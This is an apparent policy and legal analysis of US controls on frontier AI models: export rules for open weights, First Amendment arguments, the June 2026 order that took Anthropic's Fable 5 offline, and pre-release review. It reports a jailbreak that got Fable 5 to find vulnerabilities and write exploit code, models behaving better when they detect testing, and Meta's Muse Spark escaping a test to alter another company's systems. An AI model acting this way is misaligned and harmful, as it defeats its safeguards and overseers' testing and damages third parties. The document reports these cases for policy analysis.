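The exemption for open models also follows from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian items with military uses. Under section 734.7, the regulations don't cover unclassified software and technology once someone has made them public without restricting their further distribution. Posting a file on a public website is enough. K3's licence restricts some large commercial hosts but lets people redistribute the weights, so K3 would probably qualify. China's draft export rules of October 2026 contain a similar exemption for technology that is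 already public.

Under this exclusion, someone ordinarily doesn't need a licence to send a published file abroad. The exclusion leaves open whether the government could require permission to publish the file in the first place. Until the developer uploads the weights, BIS has authority over them if they are American or fall under its rule on foreign-made weights. Uploading them to a public site makes them available to people in every country. BIS evidently thought it could have required a licence for such an upload, because it wrote that the benefits of allowing weights "to be published without a license currently outweigh the risks".

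BIS can change its own regulations and has narrowed the exclusion for published material before. Some encryption software remains under the EAR even after publication, as do certain computer files for making guns when someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or machine tool. BIS could try to add a similar exception for weights above some threshold. It based the January 2025 rule mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would be less of an obstacle than it is for sanctions.

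Such an exception would let BIS prosecute anyone who published without permission, which would deter some developers more than others. Meta has offices, staff and customers in the United States, so it would be unlikely to publish without permission. BIS could also claim authority over a Chinese developer that had trained its model on American chips, but it could enforce that claim only with threats like those that failed to delay K3.

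### The fight over encryption

The US government has tried once before to control software by treating it as an export. In the early 1990s, the State Department regulated encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It classed the software as a munition, and publishing an encryption program on the internet counted as an export and required a licence.

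Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes the case that became a symbol of resistance to these controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, had developed an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share both the source code, the program as a human writes it, and an academic paper explaining the method. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and a district court ruled that the code was speech, just as the paper was. The court extended this ruling to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer translates source code into before running it.

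The Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but on narrower grounds. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations, and it expressly declined to rule on object code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before the rehearing, so the most famous ruling in the field has no legal force.

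Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licence requirement was unconstitutional. The government had just changed the rules, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court.

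The government had been loosening the rules since 1996, when President Clinton transferred most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Under the new rules people could freely export encryption source code printed in a book, but needed a licence to post the same code online. This was hard to defend because someone abroad could scan the book. MIT Press had already published the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book in 1995. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post encryption source code publicly without waiting for a licence, as long as they told the government where to find it. It also let companies sell most consumer encryption products abroad after a technical review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, credits his case with changing the rules. American software companies, which were losing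 sales to foreign competitors, had also lobbied hard for this.

Model weights resemble encryption software. Both are files that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and the government is concerned with what they do. The EAR still state that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contains, and officials would presumably say the same about weights. Foreign suppliers can also undermine the controls on both. If the United States bans encryption exports, customers can still buy strong encryption in Switzerland, and if it bans the publication of American weights, people can still download a strong model such as K3.

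A frontier model costs far more to replace than encryption software did. One student wrote Snuffle, and a competent cryptographer in another country could have written something equally good from published mathematics. Only a few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a government that stops one of them from publishing could withhold something that most people have no other way to get. A licence rule for weights therefore has a better chance of working than the encryption rules had, but it loses that advantage if even one other well-funded developer, such as a company in Beijing, is willing to publish an equivalent model.

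Printing the weights would not get around the rules either. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, which would fill about a billion pages at 3,000 characters per page. More importantly for the courts, no reader could learn anything from those pages.

### Whether weights are speech

If publishing weights counts as speech, a licence requirement is a prior restraint, meaning the speaker needs official permission in advance. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because an official can prevent speech before a judge has considered it. If weights are more like a machine part, the government needs far less justification for requiring a licence.

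Rozenshtein thinks weights count as a machine rather than as speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights mainly determine how a computer turns an input into an output. Even an expert can't understand them by reading the numbers. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, almost any object would be speech. Weights do contain a compressed record of their training data, and the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but Rozenshtein thinks people use weights mainly to run a model, not to study that record.

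Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. That act would carry a message, though the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message. The second covers rules that prevent people from using a model at all, since a government can't ban a video game merely because the file on the disc consists of machine instructions. Rozenshtein considers this less of a problem for weights because most people use AI through hosted services and don't need the file. That was a fair description of most users in 2024, but a researcher who has to inspect the weights does need the file, as does a company that has to keep its data on its own machines.

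*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the opposing case. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Paradis distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A large language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection and how to balance it, so that the model will represent the world in a certain way. The law protects the same kind of choice when an anthology editor makes it.

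Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024, three months after Rozenshtein's article. The majority said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, and can be even when a company uses algorithms to curate it. Paradis also disputes that speech must be human-readable. The First Amendment protects what is etched on a CD, which is unreadable without a player, and instrumental music, which has no literal meaning. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC, which suggests to Paradis that the weights contain a point of view.

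The CD comparison is the weakest part of this argument. A CD plays back a recording that someone chose to make, while a language model can generate arguments for either side of almost any question. Paradis accepts that models don't convey definite ideas as a sentence does, but doesn't see why this should matter under existing doctrine. The editorial argument is harder to dismiss, because developers make deliberate choices about what their models will output. But they don't make those choices by picking individual weights, and a government worried about cyberattacks isn't objecting to the opinions in a model's output.

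Courts could also take an intermediate position, as they have with source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the program did and affected speech only incidentally. A judge could apply similar reasoning to weights, and BIS would then have to show that its rule served a substantial interest and restricted no more expression than necessary.

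### Which controls would survive

Entry 4E091 would have been fairly safe from a free-speech challenge because it applied to weights that companies wanted to keep secret, not to anything they were trying to communicate to the public. Exempting published weights also let BIS avoid a lawsuit from people who wanted to publish, who had the strongest free-speech claim. BIS didn't give this as a reason for the exemption, but anyone who removes it will have to defend the new rule against that claim.

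In Rozenshtein's view, the government could generally require a licence for publishing model weights as well as for exporting them privately. It would have to exempt research papers and human-readable source code, and it might lose in court if its rule made some lawful use of a model impossible.

Paradis would subject laws on the size, development or dissemination of language models to strict scrutiny. A licence requirement for publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be vulnerable, since compute is a weak indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. A rule limited to models shown in tests to be able to help build a biological weapon would be easier to defend as narrowly tailored. Paradis also notes that national-security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. Paradis would leave governments more freedom to regulate algorithms and to prohibit, for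 example, AI systems from producing instructions for making illegal drugs. Such prohibitions suit hosted models better than open ones, because users of open models can remove the safeguards.

Paradis's argument also covers only language models. Paradis assumes that a model trained on protein structures receives no more protection than scientific data generally do. The government might therefore be freer to restrict specialised biological models, some of which are small enough to need very little hardware.

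Whether model weights are speech was still an open question in October 2026. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections despite this uncertainty. This seems prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after developers and officials had come to depend on it.

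The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed period, must go to court to make a refusal final, and must prove that the film is unprotected. The court must rule promptly. If the same rules applied to weights, a developer would submit a finished model, BIS would have perhaps a few weeks to test it, and BIS would then have to persuade a judge if it wanted to stop the release.

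For most of the world, BIS would have presumed that a licence under 4E091 should be denied unless the applicant showed otherwise. The 2018 act also exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although developers can still bring constitutional claims. The Ninth Circuit objected to the encryption rules partly because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little procedural protection. If BIS deleted only the exemption for published weights, the rule would be open to the same objection.

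## Switching off a hosted model: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. Until then, the government had applied export controls on AI almost entirely to chips. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before enforced these controls to control access to a model.

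### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

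The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. 9to5Mac reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

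Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no details, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood the real concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

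The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but naming the models makes its claim more useful than a general assurance.

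A group linked to China had also reportedly gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) connects the concern to a South Korean telecommunications provider among Anthropic's partners. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the account of a China-linked group came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

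On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, but he did not mention Fable 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### One company and no way to check passports

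Lutnick needed only Anthropic to comply, because it controlled who could use the models, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Users didn't have to do anything, since they had no copies to hand over or hide. They would have noticed immediately if Anthropic had kept the public service running, so the government had little need for inspectors.

The same control made the repair possible. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 on 1 July got it, though many probably didn't want it, since it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

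Anthropic could not carry out the order as written, because it had no reliable way to check in real time which users were foreign nationals. Under the export rules, that term broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An internet address gives a rough location and a bank card gives a billing country, but neither reliably distinguishes a Canadian working in Ohio from an American colleague. Business accounts are even harder to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees, or a product whose customers Anthropic has never dealt with. Anthropic could be sure of excluding everyone the order covered only by cutting off all users.

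The 26 June letter avoided the problem by listing approved organisations and covering their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to recognise about a hundred institutions but did not have to check their employees' nationality. That works for a specialised security tool, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the worldwide shutdown and used export law knowing Anthropic would have no other way to comply. There is decent evidence for this. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Sacks's account is similar. If this is right, the order achieved what officials intended, but only because Anthropic couldn't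 tell which of its users were American. Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to stop Americans in America from using an American product. If Anthropic had verified every customer's citizenship, it could have kept serving Americans that evening, and officials would have needed some other law to take the model offline altogether.

### Whether an answer is an export

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS normally announces licence requirements in published rules, but it can also privately notify one company by letter that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment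 to specific Chinese buyers, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a mismatch between the order's breadth and the regulation Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the EAR, which concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Fear of Chinese military intelligence might justify cutting off users in China, but it does not explain well why a Danish hospital would be cut off.

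Lutnick also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process the act requires before the government names such a technology. They also asked about the evidence for the order and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an order letter of this kind did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Whether that answer is sufficient depends on which of the two provisions the order relied on.

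A more basic difficulty is that an export licence requirement applies only if somebody exports something. Exporting ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. The EAR also cover "deemed exports", which happen entirely within the United States. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an engineer shows a Brazilian colleague in Boston the design of a controlled machine, the law treats this as exporting the design to Brazil.

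The definition depends on the word "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology, because the technology stays hidden. A Fable 5 user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, which stay on the server. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The Harvard essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat each exchange as a release of the model.

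Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly, since ordinary users never receive the weights. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Users do receive answers, so this theory avoids the problem with "release". But Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help build. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

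The third theory, that access itself is an export, has little support in past practice. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access to controlled American technology under export law, and Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law didn't cover it. This counts against the Commerce Department's position but isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law.

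### The distillation argument

The department's best reply is probably that access to a model allows distillation. If a foreign laboratory can collect enough of Fable 5's answers to train a model with similar abilities, access gives it much of what the weights would have. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has repeatedly warned that Chinese developers extract its models' capabilities this way.

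The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a deemed export just because the model could be distilled.

The comparison favors Anthropic more than the essay suggests in one respect, because someone who receives object code has the whole working program and can run it forever, while a Fable 5 user has only some answers and loses access to the model when Anthropic closes the account. But distillation weakens Anthropic's side of the comparison, since it is a practical way to copy a model's abilities and several laboratories have been accused of doing it on a large scale. A court that cared about practical consequences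 might take the risk of distillation more seriously than that of decompiling a program.

Even so, the risk of distillation doesn't justify this particular order. Distillation takes large numbers of carefully chosen questions, which most customers don't send. A restriction on bulk access, or on customers whose identity Anthropic could not verify, would have addressed the risk. The argument also applies to every hosted model worth copying, so accepting it would let BIS require a licence for foreign use of almost any such model.

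The government had other legal options, but none fit well. The January 2025 rule covered transfers of weights and expressly excluded remote access. Sanctions law covers "transactions", not just exports, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But its exemption for informational materials would complicate its use here, as it would for sanctions on Moonshot, and it has no equivalent of the private letter that takes effect the same evening.

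### The lawsuit

Anthropic objected to the order but did not wait for a court to decide whether it was lawful. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead, filing *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2026).

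According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeds what either the Export Control Reform Act or the sanctions law allows. Legion also says that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. It calls its injury "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That seems exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models remained available. But Legion did lose, without warning, a service it had a contract to use.

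Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they can continue if the defendant might do the same thing again. Legion could point to Lutnick's letter of 26 June. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that he reserved the right in it to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Because the 2018 act limits court review, Legion would also have to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

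The legal question is still open, but that had little effect on how well the order worked. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it misjudged the law, and it needed the government's cooperation on future releases. A company in that position will probably obey first, even if it expects to win in court. A single letter with a weak legal basis can therefore keep a model offline for weeks. Such a letter is a much less reliable foundation for a permanent licensing system, because a company that stands to lose a year's revenue has far more reason to sue.

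### What the shutdown prevented, and what it cost

Hoefer describes two standards for deciding whether to control a model. Under the first, the government controls a model only if it would let adversaries do something they cannot already do with other tools. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown achieved nothing by the first standard against the technique in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have switched to Kimi K2.7.

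However, Anthropic also says that the model behind Fable 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards kept those abilities from the public. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Anthropic expects that people will eventually find them. An official who took the Amazon report as a warning that the safeguards were weaker than advertised had a reason to close access while somebody checked. But Anthropic says it had already worked with the US government to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

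The order was meant to protect the United States and its allies from hackers, but it also took Mythos 5 from the people using it for defence. American institutions lost it for two weeks and some foreign partners for longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government urging it to reverse the decision. The damage is hard to estimate, since a delay in finding a flaw does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw first.

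Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that they should not see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, because the United States may have had a legitimate security concern. This is a fair point about motive, and Americans lost access too. But a bank in Frankfurt choosing a supplier will care more about whether it could lose access again than about why it happened.

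Competitors immediately used the order to promote their own models. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 13 June and promoted it as available without borders to any company with the hardware to run it. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On 14 June, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order.

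The releases can't have been entirely a response to the order, because training a model takes too long. Z.ai may have moved its release date, and it certainly had a better sales pitch than a week earlier. Advertising also reflects what sellers think customers fear, and is only indirect evidence of what customers buy. Chinese open-weight models were already gaining users quickly before June, largely because of their price. At most, the evidence shows that the order gave foreign customers a new reason to make a switch many were already making. That is still a real drawback, and it would grow with each similar order, because later orders can't cut off customers who have moved to downloaded weights.

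### Models still in the laboratory, and models abroad

A letter about a model Anthropic had not yet released would have had a firmer legal basis in one respect. Before release, most of the foreigners with access are the developer's own employees, and giving them the weights probably is a release of technology. The government could therefore forbid it without arguing that an answer from a server is an export.

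A ban on foreign nationals would affect the laboratory's research. It could remove enough people to slow a project, including, as Rozenshtein points out, some of those needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. Lutnick evidently saw this problem, since his 26 June letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that such a ban locks out most of a laboratory's engineers, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since the ban doesn't apply to immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents. The remaining staff could still finish training the model.

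The June order influenced the next American release without a second public order. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked OpenAI to limit the release. The request to OpenAI also weakens the suspicion, common in the first days, that the administration was only pursuing its older quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to submit a model if it didn't volunteer. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That threat is credible to any company that watched Anthropic lose its best product for nearly three weeks.

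A US order to switch off a hosted model is credible because the companies are American. In the eleven days before it published Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot could also have closed access to the model with a single decision, but only officials in Beijing could have ordered it to.

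## Government review of models before release

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale, when Anthropic already had customers to cut off. A government could instead examine a model before release and hold it back if the results were bad. For a hosted model, this mainly avoids disruption, since the developer can still switch the model off later, but nobody can reverse the release of an open-weight model.

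To review a model before release, a government needs to know that the model exists, test it, decide whether it can be released, and have the legal power to delay or forbid the release. If any of these is missing, a developer can ignore or mislead the government.

### What each step needs

A developer could have to notify the government when a training run will use more than a set amount of compute, or when a model shows a dangerous ability. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, used compute to trigger mandatory testing. Compute gives the earlier warning because developers plan it in advance. But the duty has to apply to the plan, since a large cluster passes any likely threshold quickly. Suppose 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 4 × 10¹⁹ in total. The time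 they need to reach 10²⁶ operations is:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

They would pass 10²⁵, the threshold in European law, in three days.

A review trigger based on training compute misses a model that gains its abilities with little compute, through distillation or better training methods. A trigger based on capability can catch that model, but only after somebody has tested it, and a developer that does its own testing has a commercial reason not to be thorough. A sensible rule would use both triggers, so that the government uses compute to decide which developers to question and test results to decide which models to worry about.

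Testing takes staff, time and access to the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework, warns that a review "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards. The framework assumed that private assessors would do the testing, but there is no private assessment industry yet. The institute thinks government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

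Even good testers can miss problems, as Fable 5's jailbreak showed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better during testing than after release.

Officials need to set the standard for approving a release before the review begins. Testers can report how many software flaws a model exploited, but officials have to decide how many are too many. The review also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic refusal would let an understaffed agency block a model by doing nothing, while automatic approval would let a developer get a model through by waiting until the time runs out.

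The power to forbid a release has to come from Congress. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The developer must also be technically able to obey. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

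### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

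Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order sets no period between this limited release and the public launch.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Most of the order's provisions concern the defence of computer networks. Because the tests focus on hacking, a model that was ordinary at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify.

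The order also disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approves of the design but points out that a voluntary scheme can't bind an unwilling developer. The disclaimer gives developers little protection because it limits only what that section of the order authorises, so the Commerce Department remained free to use export law against Anthropic. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

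The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the "voluntary" process worked in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June but switched to a limited one, a change that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI cooperated but opposed making such a process standard in the long run.

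*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story carried by ChinaTechNews, reported in July that the government was deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

### Licensing without a licence

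Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagrees with the White House. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. Conner had already argued in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that no single step amounts to licensing, but officials now determine the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argues that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

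Others with different politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, says that when Trump signed the order, its author predicted an involuntary preapproval regime.

Conner is right about the effect on large American developers of closed models. OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request and waited for permission to widen access. But a licensing system normally has published criteria, a deadline and an appeals process, and OpenAI had none of these. Transformer calls this the worst version of licensing, because officials act arbitrarily and after the fact.

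The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and refused to publish it, so outsiders can't compare it with the order. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covers, who can see its terms, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In December the administration and the companies added a second set of voluntary commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors could give the government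 better information about unreleased models, but the accord gives it no new power to block their release.

### The exemption for open-weight models

In August, Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and MacCarthy thinks they "overshot".

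MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because the outside testing company had misconfigured the test. The model altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after releasing the model to the public. Meta planned to release version 1.2 with open weights, which would apparently exempt that version from review even though Meta could never withdraw published copies of it, whereas it could switch off 1.1.

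The exemption means that review misses open models, whose release nobody can reverse. If officials could review only open or only closed models, they would do better to review the open ones, since they could rely on switching off the closed ones.

There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. American open models have mostly been weaker than the best closed ones, so few may reach the framework's threshold. If Chinese developers keep publishing, delaying Meta's release mostly helps them. These are good reasons to approve an open model that adds little to what people can already download, but exempting open models means assuming they add little when a review could establish whether they do.

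A more technical objection is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, by distilling or fine-tuning them. This answers only part of the objection, because the developer of a closed model can detect such attempts and close the account. It would be better for reviewers to remove the safeguards themselves, as an attacker would, and judge the model by what it can then do.

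Review could also be part of a deal to get more open models published. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose letting laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

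### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would give pre-release review a legal basis. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that under all three bills a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up tests, and the government could block dangerous models. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
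|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Approval before release | No, but the government can block a dangerous model | Yes, for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
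| Limits on capability growth | No | No | The regulator can require them |

Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act since the summer. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor. It would have let the Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

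The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into a formal licensing regime. Developers could then cite a statute in court, which OpenAI could not do in June. If the act covered open weights, it would also need the free-speech protections that Vagle recommends for any licensing of open weights.

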